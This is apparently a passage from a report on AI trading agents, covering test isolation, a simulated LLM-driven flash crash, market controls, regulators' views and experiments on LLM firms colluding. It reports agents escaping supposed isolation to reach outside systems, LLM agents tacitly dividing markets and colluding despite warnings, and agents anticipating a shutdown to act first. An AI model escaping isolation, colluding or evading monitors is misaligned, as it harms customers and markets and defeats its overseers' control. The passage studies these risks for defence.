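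### What sealing costs

Tomašev and colleagues write that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", because an agent economy is valuable only if it can affect the world outside. Every useful channel is also a possible route for harm, a conflict that the follow-up calls the leakage problem.

Human approval is already slow for a single Robinhood customer, and it becomes expensive for a whole market. If each trade took 30 seconds to review, the operator would need eleven full-time reviewers for 10,000 trades a day. According to the follow-up, a highly capable system might also overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers.

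The cost and delay of safety checks can also put careful agents at a disadvantage. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests certificates that would let safer agents charge more for their services. This might work for an agent that sells research, but it would help a trader much less, because an exchange gives no better price to a certified buyer.

A paper account gives the team real prices and news but sends none of its orders to the market, so the owner can test the team on current events while the team cannot affect anyone. However, the owner learns nothing about real fills or price impact.

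### Regulators' testing schemes

Tomašev and colleagues recommend pilot projects in regulatory sandboxes, where firms and researchers test small agent economies under a regulator's supervision. Their examples include a university's energy grid and a city's delivery vehicles, but no financial market.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has set up two related schemes. Its Supercharged Sandbox gives firms computing power and data for early experiments. AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to try a system in real use, with support from the FCA and a technical partner. The FCA announced the first group of firms in December 2025, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The uses it listed were mostly services for customers, such as financial guidance and handling complaints, and did not include autonomous trading.

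In a trading trial under such a scheme, the regulator could compare orders from several firms' teams and see whether they all react to the same news in the same way, which no firm can find out alone.

### Isolation that does not depend on the agent's beliefs

A test is safe only if the agents stay within its boundaries. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with one another and broke into an outside platform, according to an August report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a misconfigured test had let Claude models reach real systems.

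Neither case involved trading, but trading agents carry the same risk. An agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation may take less care with orders that are real. Isolation therefore has to come from the network and the credentials, not from what the agent is told. If the test machine cannot reach a live broker and holds no key that a live broker would accept, the agent's orders cannot reach the market.

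TradeGauntlet meets this standard for orders because its matching program has no connection to a broker or an exchange. Paper accounts need more care because they often use the same software as real accounts, with only a different address and key. The machine running the test should hold only the paper key, and its firewall should block the live address. Before each test, a script without a language model can try to reach the live broker and an unrelated website. The test should start only if both attempts fail.

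### From replay to live money

Yu and colleagues used returns to decide which methods to move from replay to paper trading and then to live trading. Their results are a warning against using returns to decide whether a team is safe to advance. All eight machine-learning methods they advanced to paper trading had made money in a replay of 2025, but only two made money on paper in mid-2026. The other six methods they advanced, including those based on language models, had all lost money in the replay but all made money on paper. An owner should instead advance a team based on whether its controls work.

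| Stage | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|
| Replay | The order gate rejects every forbidden order that testers insert, and the team's ledger matches a separate calculation |
| Simulated order book | The team stays within its joint limit and loss limit during shocks, under several assumptions about price impact |
| Market of AI agents | The team stays within its loss limit even when other agents with the same model sell at once |
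| Paper account | For 60 trading days, every position has its stop and the records match the broker's; the kill switch also works in a drill |
| Small live account | Trading costs and drawdown stay within margins that the owner set in advance |

Testers can insert forbidden orders on any past date, but judging the team's own decisions requires dates that its models haven't memorized. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives a method for estimating how strongly a model has memorized a given company and period. An owner could exclude the cases with high estimates. A low estimate doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorized the case, because a different prompt might still elicit the information.

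At every stage, the owner should also review the orders that the gate rejected, since they show how heavily the team depends on it.

The 60 days of paper trading are a minimum, because a system that breaches its limits about once a month could still complete them without a breach. Inserting faults is therefore a better way to test rare events than waiting for them to happen.

Comparing the profits of two versions of a team also requires a baseline. Barton and colleagues found a spread of about $3,500 between groups of agents with identical prompts. Running two identical copies of the team shows how much profits differ by chance.

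After introducing a new model or changing a trading rule, the owner should test the team in replay again. Once the team has traded a small live account, the owner should increase the sum in steps, because the owner can learn almost nothing from a $2,000 account about how a $2 million order would move the price.

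## Hundreds of AI agents in one simulated market crash

Even if an owner tests a team carefully, hundreds of other teams may react to the same news by selling the same share. When many traders make the same move at about the same time, it is called herding. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour. According to the leading explanation, one large automated sale started the fall. As prices swung more widely, fewer traders were willing to buy, so each further sale pushed prices down more.

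*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, whose code audit found no limits enforced outside the model, also simulates such crashes. The researchers measured how three language models respond to bad news and falling prices, then simulated a single market with up to 800 agents that respond the same way. With 400 agents, a single fake headline caused a flash crash in every run.

### How three models answered bad news

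The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each prompt described a holding of 300 shares, the profit or loss on it, and the share's prices over the last five minutes. The model had to reply with one order to buy, sell or hold. Half the prompts also contained an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The prompts also differed in the company, the recent price change and whether the holding was already losing money. There were 108 prompts in total, and each model answered each one three times.

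With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold in 77% of cases. They almost always sold all 300 shares. Without the headline, the models behaved quite differently:

- Luna never traded.
- DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if the holding was already losing money.
- Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just bought the shares, but sometimes sold if they were losing money.

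A separate test replaced the investigation with a profit warning or the chief executive's resignation. It also used a second prompt that imitated a trading team, with summaries from analysts and a risk manager who urged the trader to protect capital. DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of 27 cases for every combination of headline and prompt, and Luna sold in at least 20. Debates in a real team might change the decision more than an imitation in one prompt can.

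The researchers also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold everything when shown a fake press release that, in 2000, cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes. DeepSeek and Gemini also sold in at least 90% of cases when shown either a false 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account or a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 answers to these two, nearly always because the news was unconfirmed. The fourth hoax, a fake tweet from the drug company Eli Lilly, made Gemini sell in 97% of cases, DeepSeek in 25% and Luna in none.

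Gemini's caution about the 2013 tweet depended on remembering the hoax. When the tweet named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax. When "the President" replaced his name, Gemini sold in 96% of cases. A model's performance on a famous hoax is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a new one.

### How much selling the market can absorb

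The simulated market has one stock, worth $100 a share, and runs for an hour in one-second steps. Value traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, trading 80 shares per second for each dollar of difference. In a calm market, each share of net selling lowers the price by $0.0004. This price impact rises up to fivefold as the price becomes more volatile, to imitate the 2010 flash crash.

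Each agent manages 300 shares for one private investor and decides once every 240 seconds, about as long as TradingAgents takes to decide. The agents decide at staggered times. The program draws each decision from the measured probabilities instead of calling a model every time. When Luna instead made the decisions live after the headline, as a check, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 runs with 400, the same as with the drawn decisions.

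A steady sale pushes the price down until the value traders buy as fast as the seller sells. At that point:

fall in dollars = shares sold per second ÷ 80

At a starting price of $100, a fall of $1 is also a fall of 1%. The formula predicts the effect of two steady sales well, but not the effect of the agents' sales after the fake headline.

| Sale | Shares per second | Estimated fall | Measured fall |
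|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 200 | $2.50 | 2.6% |
| 220,000 shares over five minutes | 733 | $9.17 | 9.2% |
| 120,000 shares held by 400 agents, over four minutes | 500 | $6.25 | 9.6% |

The agents sell the same number of shares as the first seller but do more harm because they sell two and a half times as fast. The true estimate for the agents is slightly lower, at $5.83, because one in fifteen of them does not receive the headline.

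The measured fall is larger mainly because the agents' orders arrive in bursts. An agent sells all 300 shares at once, which lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by up to 60 cents in a volatile one. If three agents sell in the same second, the price can drop by $1.80 before the value traders catch up. The measured figure is also larger because it records the lowest point, whereas the formula gives the average fall during a sale.

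The runs with 200 agents support this explanation. The formula gives a fall of about $3, well below the researchers' 5% threshold for a flash crash, yet 92% of the runs crashed. No run crashed when price impact stayed constant or when each agent split its sale into four smaller orders. With 400 agents, neither change prevented a crash in any run.

These crashes were brief. In one run, the price stayed near $100 for four minutes after the headline, fell to about $91 as the agents' orders arrived, and recovered within minutes. In the runs with 400 agents, the agents' owners still lost an average of 5.2% of their holdings because the agents had sold at low prices. Anyone who sold the share short before planting the headline could have profited without hacking any of the agents.

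### Crashes without a false headline

Some agents also deepened price falls that began with someone else's sale. When the smaller sale in the table lowered the price, DeepSeek agents began to lose money and sold too. About a third of the runs ended in a flash crash with 200 of them in the market, and 94% did with 300. Gemini agents did some buying as the price fell, so it took 600 of them to cause a crash in more than half the runs. Luna agents made no difference because they ignored price changes.

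In the larger sale, which imitates the 2010 flash crash, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall in price from 9.2% to 17.3%. Their owners ended up 6.9% worse off than an investor who held the shares throughout. No agent in these runs had read false news or received a planted instruction.

Faster models would make this worse. When the DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the fall reached 35.9%, because more of their sales arrived before the original seller had finished.

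### What each control prevented

The researchers tested three controls outside the model. An order freeze blocks new orders from the agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within 60 seconds. A loss halt stops an agent from trading once it has lost $900 (3% of a full position), and comes with a cap of 300 shares per agent. A source check lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

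The table gives the average maximum drawdown with 400 DeepSeek agents. It also includes the trading pause that US exchanges apply to large companies' shares.

| Control | Fake headline | Smaller sale | Larger sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss halt and share cap | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
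| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze, loss halt and share cap | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All of these | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The source check removes the effect of the headline but doesn't stop agents from reacting to prices. It also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs, because 200 agents are usually enough to cause a crash. A check of only the publisher's name would probably have passed all four real hoaxes, which came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press release service.

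The loss halt takes effect late when a headline sets off the selling, because the first agents sell before any of them has lost money. Once the price is down about 3%, the remaining agents reach their loss limit and stop trading. The market still crashed in 6% of these runs.

The order freeze is the most effective single control because it reacts to the first few sales and blocks the rest. It doesn't have to judge whether the news is true, and it works even if every agent uses the same model.

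### Why a stop-loss made the crash worse

A stop-loss and a loss halt can both trigger at a 3% loss, but only the stop-loss sells into the falling market. When the researchers replaced the loss halt with a stop-loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first agents to reach the threshold sold, their sales pushed other agents past it, and those agents sold as well.

Such a cascade can become a collapse. If all 400 stops fire within a few seconds, 120,000 shares reach the market almost at once. Even if each share sold moved the price only as much as it does in a calm market, these sales would lower the price by $48, and value traders would have almost no time to respond. A loss halt instead leaves the shares in the agents' accounts, so value traders can bring the price back up.

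The 50 runs without a collapse were probably those with Luna agents and the smaller sale. Luna agents don't sell in response to price changes, and a 2.6% fall would not reach the 3% threshold.

The order freeze did not help, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. After the larger sale, the price collapsed in all 150 runs even with the freeze on. Stops placed with a broker, like STEWARD's, would also bypass a freeze in the owner's code, and STEWARD's circuit breaker would add to the selling.

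A stop-loss is still a reasonable way for one small account to limit losses in a heavily traded share, because its sale hardly moves the price. It becomes dangerous when many accounts hold the same share with similar thresholds, and no owner can see how many do. Real stop-losses would be more spread out than the simulated ones, and the price bands on a US exchange would slow such a sudden fall. The size of the simulated collapse is therefore less reliable than the finding that automatic selling can start a cascade.

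A loss halt has its own drawback, which the simulation partly hides because the share's true value stays at $100, so the price recovers and an agent that stops trading does well. The researchers therefore ran another test in which the true value fell by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who held their shares. With the order freeze and loss halt, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

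That test covers a single drop. If a company's value kept falling for days, a halted account would go on losing money, so a person would have to decide whether to sell. For options or positions bought with borrowed money, waiting for that decision could be very expensive.

### Why the exchange's pause did not start

US exchanges introduced Limit Up-Limit Down after the 2010 crash. In the researchers' version, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

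After the fake headline, the pause never started in the 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents sold fast enough to cause a crash but slowly enough that the average fell with the price. Suppose the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The five-minute average is then $96.80. The lower limit is 5% below that, at $91.96, so the price has fallen 8% without reaching it.

Trading did pause about twice per run during the larger sale, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%. In the simulation, the agents' orders waited during a pause and could still go through afterwards. A pause also stops the value traders from buying, whereas the order freeze stops only the agents.

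Exchange pauses remain useful against sudden errors, such as an order that would move the price by 10% in a second.

### Different models, different clocks

Mixing models, a common suggestion for preventing herding, barely helped against the fake headline in the simulation because all three models usually sold on it. The table shows how often the headline caused a flash crash when the researchers changed one feature of the market. The agents followed DeepSeek's answers in every row except the mixed one.

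| Change | Runs that crashed, 200 agents | Runs that crashed, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five investor personalities | 4% | 100% |
| Headline reaches half the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Twice as much buying by value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Decision cycles between 60 and 600 seconds | 0% | 13% |

Mixing models helped more when agents reacted to prices. During the larger sale, 400 agents with mixed models deepened the fall to 12.8%, compared with 17.3% for DeepSeek alone. The fall was smaller with mixed models because a third of the agents followed Luna and did not sell.

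The personalities ranged from a long-term saver to a day trader. Some agents ignored the headline. However, some Luna agents instructed to follow trends sold in response to price changes, which Luna agents had never done before. As a result, 400 Luna agents turned the smaller sale into a flash crash in every run.

Varied decision cycles made the most difference because they spread the sales over up to ten minutes. Real teams do not act on a shared schedule, so this is the most important qualification of the main result. But varied cycles only raised the number of agents needed to cause a crash, and 600 agents with varied cycles still crashed the market in 97% of runs.

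Outside this market, the evidence on herding is mixed. In the Federal Reserve experiments, LLM agents herded less than people did, but *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a simulated market in which more capable models acted more alike after reading the same misleading commentary. It also cites a study of prediction markets in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. An owner who polls several models may get far less independent advice than the number of models would imply.

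### The cost of false halts

An order freeze sometimes stops trading when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour, the freeze halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. At ten minutes each, Gemini's freezes would take up 24 minutes of the hour. Gemini agents trigger more freezes because they trade more in response to small price changes, and their own trades can move the price enough to cause one.

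A fall of more than three standard deviations, measured in a calm market, triggered the freeze. Raising the threshold to five reduced false halts to 0.2 per hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. Together with the loss halt, the looser freeze still kept every drawdown within 1.5 percentage points of its level without agents.

With the original freeze and the loss halt, Gemini agents' trading fell from 9.8% of their holdings per calm hour to 4.1%. Much of this drop probably came from the 300-share cap, which stopped agents from adding to their existing holdings. With a 600-share cap, they traded as much as they did without controls, and the drawdowns under the loss halt hardly changed.

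### How far the numbers apply to real markets

The number of agents needed to cause a crash depends on the stock, and grows roughly in proportion to the depth of its market. In the basic simulation, selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, which is typical of a thinly traded company. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run.

The researchers point out that 1,500 is about 1% of the number of agent accounts at Robinhood. This comparison makes the danger seem more imminent than it is, because each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the same stock, while Robinhood's agent accounts held about $1,700 each on average. Together, the simulated agents hold $45 million, or 18% of all the money in Robinhood's agent accounts. It seems very unlikely that so large a share of that money would be invested in one medium-sized company. Small companies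 are more exposed, as are any markets where professional firms let agents trade large sums.

The results also depend on sampling, because each model's behaviour in each situation comes from only nine answers. When the researchers resampled these answers, the price fall in the larger sale with 400 DeepSeek agents stayed between 15.8% and 18.1% in most cases. For 800 Gemini agents in the smaller sale, the share of runs that crashed varied from 0% to 100%. The evidence for how Gemini reacts to prices is therefore much weaker than the evidence for how it reacts to the headline, since it sold every time it was shown the headline.

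The simulation also leaves out people who might buy during a panic or join the selling. Its agents follow one headline and one stock, and cannot move money elsewhere. These simplifications make the exact thresholds unreliable, but the order freeze and loss halt worked in all 15 variations of the market. They kept each drawdown within 1.1 percentage points of what it was without agents.

### What the Bank of England is worried about

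Central banks are studying the same problem. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee watches for threats to the whole UK financial system. In October 2025, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, saw no systemic risk from AI in markets yet but named herding as a possible one. By April 2026, the Bank was telling Parliament's Treasury Committee that such risks were likely to increase, perhaps rapidly. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank rejected the Treasury Committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach and pointed to its own simulations.

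On 30 June, Sarah Breeden, the bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave the fullest account of its thinking in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond alike to the same trigger could then make prices more volatile in a crisis, especially if their goals had drifted from those their owners set. She wanted regulators to ask not only whether each firm uses its own model well, but also whether the financial system can observe and contain the behaviour of many models.

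Breeden also raised the idea of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She presented this as a research question, not a policy. In the FARSIGHT simulation, the models caused a crash without being faulty. Selling after a report of an investigation is defensible for one investor, but it became destructive because hundreds of agents did it within four minutes.

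She also suggested including public goals in agents' objectives. For example, an agent might avoid selling in a panic even if that meant a slightly worse result for its owner. Owners would have little reason to choose such an agent voluntarily, and a goal written into a prompt would be no more dependable than any other instruction.

The research that Breeden referred to is a joint project with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. According to BIS, the researchers want to find out what makes the models' decisions more or less alike, how stress amplifies this similarity, and which interventions change it. Because the project looks at how managers divide money among investments,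 it could reveal herding that develops more slowly than a one-hour simulation of a single share can show.

In November, Hall warned that trading agents could amplify volatility, threaten liquidity and even collude, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Liquidity means the offers that let others trade without moving the price much. The FARSIGHT simulation gives an idea of how much liquidity matters. When the value traders bought half as many shares per dollar of difference, the larger sale lowered the price by 18.4% instead of 9.2%, even with no AI agents in the market.

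The Financial Policy Committee published its latest assessment on 26 November. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual agents and their interactions. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, and wants safeguards to grow as agents gain authority. It also recognizes that harm can occur even when every system works as intended.

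A survey by the bank and the FCA in October supports the view that use is limited. Business Quarter reports that, of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions under human control, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial firms in general, so the figures for trading could be quite different.

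### The case against stopping the whole market

A market-wide kill switch would cover teams whose owners had installed no controls. This is an advantage because 200 unprotected agents can be enough to crash the simulated market, however careful the others are.

In *AI and financial stability*, the economist Jon Danielsson (2025) doubts that such a switch would work as intended. He argues that a traditional circuit breaker suspends trading, but AI systems cannot simply be turned off once other systems depend on them. If banks used AI to manage their cash and provide prices to customers, switching it off could cause more disruption than the original fault. AI systems at different institutions also interact, so stopping some could leave others without the prices or trading partners they rely on.

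A shutdown could be especially bad for liquidity. If AI agents provided half the buying in a falling market, switching them all off would remove that half along with the harmful sales. The simulation with fewer value traders suggests this could double the fall. Even among the three models tested, Gemini bought some of the dips that DeepSeek sold into.

Danielsson also warns that AI systems may anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it. If an agent expects trading to stop after a 7% fall, it has a reason to sell at 6%, while it still can. That early selling could push prices down further and cause the halt. The order freeze gives agents less warning because a small but unusually fast fall triggers it.

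A switch that an official has to press may also be too slow. In the run with the fake headline, nothing visible happened for four minutes, and the crash was largely over a few minutes later. An official would have had those few minutes to identify AI agents as the cause and stop them.

Brokers could instead apply the freeze and loss halt to accounts that agents control. Both controls need only prices and positions, which brokers already have. Customers could still trade by hand while their agents were frozen. Robinhood can already tell which orders come from agents because agents trade through separate accounts. Firms that trade through their own systems would need an equivalent rule, and regulators would need a reliable way to tell which orders an AI agent had decided on.

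## Preventing two AI firms from dividing a market

When agents herd into panic selling, as in the simulated crash, their own owners lose money too. Collusion instead benefits the firms at their customers' expense. In one form, market division, each firm keeps to its own product or region and leaves the rest to its rival. An order gate can't block this because a firm only has to stop selling something, which requires no forbidden order.

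Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, found that language models can divide a market without being told to. They put two copies of the same model in charge of competing firms for 50 rounds. They instructed the agents to seek the highest long-run profit, did not mention collusion, and gave them no way to message each other. In a run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only seller of one good. Consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they did pay, fell to about 73% of its competitive level.

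In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used a similar market to test whether rules can stop AI firms from dividing it. A ban in the prompt made little difference, but a public rulebook with fines greatly reduced market division. It is less clear whether the rulebook helped buyers.

### What the firms gain by dividing the market

Two firms sell the same two goods, A and B. In each round they choose their quantities at the same time, up to 100 units per firm. The price of each good depends on how much of it the two firms sell together:

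price = 100 − total output ÷ 2

Firm 1 makes good A for $40 a unit and good B for $50. Firm 2 makes A for $50 and B for $40, so each firm makes one good more cheaply than its rival does.

The benchmark for competition is the Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm can earn more by changing only its own quantities. For each good, let *x* be the output of the firm with the lower cost and *y* the output of its rival. The most profitable choices are:

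*x* = 60 − *y* ÷ 2 and *y* = 50 − *x* ÷ 2

Together these give *x* = 46.7 and *y* = 26.7. The price is $63.33, and each firm earns $1,089 on the good it makes cheaply and $356 on the other, or $1,444 in total.

If each firm sells only the good it makes more cheaply, its most profitable quantity is 60 units. The price rises to $70 and each firm earns 60 × $30 = $1,800, which is $356 more than under competition.

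Each firm could earn still more for one round by entering the other's market. If Firm 1 also sold 20 units of B, the price of B would fall to $60 and Firm 1 would make an extra $200, while Firm 2 would lose $600. But if Firm 2 then went back to competing in both goods, Firm 1 would lose $356 in every later round. So a firm that cares even moderately about the future would stay out of its rival's market, even without an agreement.

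Lin and colleagues think their agents reasoned this way, because the agents did not return to a good they had given up. One GPT-4.1 agent wrote that it should watch for "sudden retaliation" by its competitor. But a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent considered returning to a market it had left, so some agents may not have shown this restraint.

### A ban and a rulebook

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 simulations under each of three regimes, the first of which had no rules. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs.

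The second added a written ban to each agent's prompt. It prohibited coordinating quantities, dividing the market and restricting output to raise prices, and it warned that the firms' decisions might be monitored. A firm that ignored the ban faced no penalty.

The third regime was a public rulebook with penalties. A monitoring program looked for four patterns in the firms' output:

- both firms changing their quantities sharply in the same direction at once
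- the firms' quantities staying unusually similar for several rounds
- one firm dominating the sales of a good
- a firm concentrating on one good

When the evidence was strong enough, a second program penalized the firm in fixed steps, starting with a warning, then fines, and finally suspension. The fines rose from 35% of a round's profit to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm could sell nothing for several rounds. The monitoring program used no language model. The second program could take only the actions listed in the rulebook, and it recorded each one in a log that nobody could alter.

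The rulebook also gave firms ways to get out of penalties. Warnings and suspensions expired, and a fined firm could earn a credit after two rounds of better behaviour and use it to reduce its fine. This matters most for a firm paying the 100% fine, because it earns nothing whatever it sells and its only reason to change is the chance of getting out of the penalty.

Each round, every agent received a notice with its status, its penalties so far, advice on how to recover, and the other firm's status.

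### Results of the three regimes

Each run received a score from 0, for no evidence of collusion, to 4, for severe collusion.

| Average over 90 runs | No rules | Written ban | Public rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Total profit of both firms | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

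The ban lowered the number of severe cases from 45 to 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its effect also varied by model. The average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when two Grok agents competed but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two GPT-5 Mini agents. Conduct reminders for single traders in TradeGauntlet also had uneven effects. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that agents may keep colluding despite a warning if nothing in their environment enforces it.

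With the rulebook, only five runs ended in severe collusion, and the average score fell for all six pairs of models. Without rules, mixed pairs colluded about as much as identical ones, so using different companies' models was no protection.

The program took action under the rulebook in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so part of the drop in total profit probably comes from the fines themselves. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the repeated notices to diversify. A fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would have helped to separate them.

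The researchers chose the fines and other settings after trial runs in this kind of market, then finalized them before the 90 runs. That is better than adjusting the settings to fit the final results, but they might work less well in a new market.

### Specialization is not the same as high prices

The collusion score measures how much the firms specialize compared with the competitive benchmark, not what buyers pay. Under competition, each firm's cheaper good already makes up 64% of its output. A run counts as severe if, for example, that share rises above about 84% for either firm.

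The score can therefore be too high or too low. The table shows the score for four possible outcomes, along with how much each firm sells of its cheaper and its more expensive good.

| Outcome | Units sold | Price | Profit per firm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 46.7 and 26.7 | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0 |
| Market division | 60 and 0 | $70.00 | $1,800 | 4 |
| Lopsided overproduction | 80 and 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | 4 |
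| Joint cut in output | 38.2 and 21.8 | $70.00 | $1,582 | 0 |

Lopsided overproduction counts as severe collusion even though buyers pay less and firms earn slightly less than under competition. It is also realistic, since according to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the agents in an earlier version of Lin and colleagues' experiment often settled at about 80 and 5 units.

The score shows no evidence of collusion when the firms jointly cut output, selling less of everything in the same proportions, even though the price is as high as with market division. The rulebook might not catch the cut either, because the firms would be no more specialized than competitors. Only the check for simultaneous changes seems likely to detect the cut, and only when the firms make it.

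The profit figures are another reason to doubt that the agents gained much without rules. Their average total of $79,829 is about what the two firms would have earned together in 27.6 rounds of competition. The prompts could include up to 30 rounds of market history. If the runs lasted at least that long, the firms earned less than they would have by competing.

The experiment is still good evidence that these agents respond to enforced penalties much more than to a ban, at least for behaviour the program can measure. It is weaker evidence that buyers were better off. A better rulebook would also require comparing prices with costs, but a real regulator often does not know a firm's costs.

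### How likely detection has to be

The idea behind the rulebook is that an agent doesn't need to care about the rules if breaking them doesn't pay. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues express this as a deterrence condition:

probability of detection × penalty ≥ gain from colluding

In the worked example, the gain from colluding is $356 a round. With a penalty of $1,800, which is a colluding firm's entire profit for a round, the detection rate must reach about 20%. The lower fines require much better detection.

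| Fine | Penalty on a profit of $1,800 | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | $630 | 56% |
| 75% | $1,350 | 26% |
| 100% | $1,800 | 20% |

These figures compare one round's gain with one fine, but in runs with any penalty or warning, the first took effect after about five rounds on average. By then, a firm that had divided the market from the start would have gained $1,778, so a single $1,800 fine would deter it only if detection were almost certain. Fines therefore have to continue for as long as the firms collude.

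The condition also assumes that the evidence is visible. In the experiment, the monitoring program had access to every quantity and price. If firms could hide half of their collusion from a monitor that otherwise detected 30% of it, detection would fall to 15% and even the highest fine would be too small.

Penalties also depend on knowing who the firms are. If a firm can close a fined account, open another and avoid half the fine on average, the expected penalty falls to $900 and detection has to reach 40%. This is one reason for the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues to tie every agent's identity to its legal owner.

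False accusations weaken deterrence because they make competing less profitable. If the program never fines an innocent firm, a firm that competes earns $1,444. If the program wrongly takes the firm's whole profit in 10% of rounds, the firm earns only $1,300 on average, and the detection rate for real collusion has to rise from 20% to 28% to compensate. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose cautious thresholds to avoid false accusations, although this meant missing some collusion in the early rounds.

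A severe penalty such as suspension can also hurt the buyers it is meant to protect. While one of two firms is suspended, the other has a monopoly in both goods. With a limit of 100 units, it profits most by selling 55 units of its cheaper good at $72.50 and 45 of the other at $77.50. Both prices are higher than the $70 that buyers pay when the firms divide the market. The rulebook sensibly made suspension rare, and the program refused 244 requests for it because the firms had not colluded for long enough.

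### Traders that learn to hold back

Traders in a financial market can collude by trading less. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders with private information about an asset's value. The traders, which were reinforcement-learning programs and not language models, learned to earn more than they would under competition, without any agreement or communication.

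In the standard model of such a market, holding back can be profitable. An informed trader profits by buying before the price reflects its information, but each purchase pushes the price up. A market maker sets the price from the total of all orders and can't tell informed orders from those of noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to that information.

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) compare how two informed traders behave in competition and in a cartel. For every dollar by which an asset is worth more than the market expects, each trader buys 0.71 units when competing but only 0.53 in a cartel. Suppose the asset is worth $10 more than the market expects. The competitors' orders raise the price by $6.67 on average, which leaves a profit of $3.33 on each unit. The cartel's smaller orders raise it by only $5, so each trader earns an eighth more in total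 despite buying a quarter less. The price everyone else sees then reflects less of the traders' information.

Dou and colleagues found two ways in which learning traders come to hold back. When there is little noise trading, traders can tell from the price whether someone has traded too aggressively. They can respond by trading aggressively themselves, which makes it unprofitable to be the first to do so. When there is more noise trading, traders hold back because of a learning flaw that the researchers call over-pruning bias. An aggressive trade can lose money through bad luck, and a program that stops making such trades after a few losses never learns that they are profitable on average. Fortune reports that the researchers called this result "artificial stupidity".

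A fine for avoiding aggressive trades would suit only the first cause. A program that has wrongly learned to avoid them is already earning less than it could, so the remedy is to correct how it learns. Tran and Yu report that this bias disappears when the program also learns from what its other possible trades would have earned.

It would also be hard to write a rule against trading too little. Each trader in the example buys 25% less than it would if the two competed, but a cautious owner could cause the same reduction by setting a position limit. A regulator that fined small orders would risk penalizing teams that follow the advice to limit their positions.

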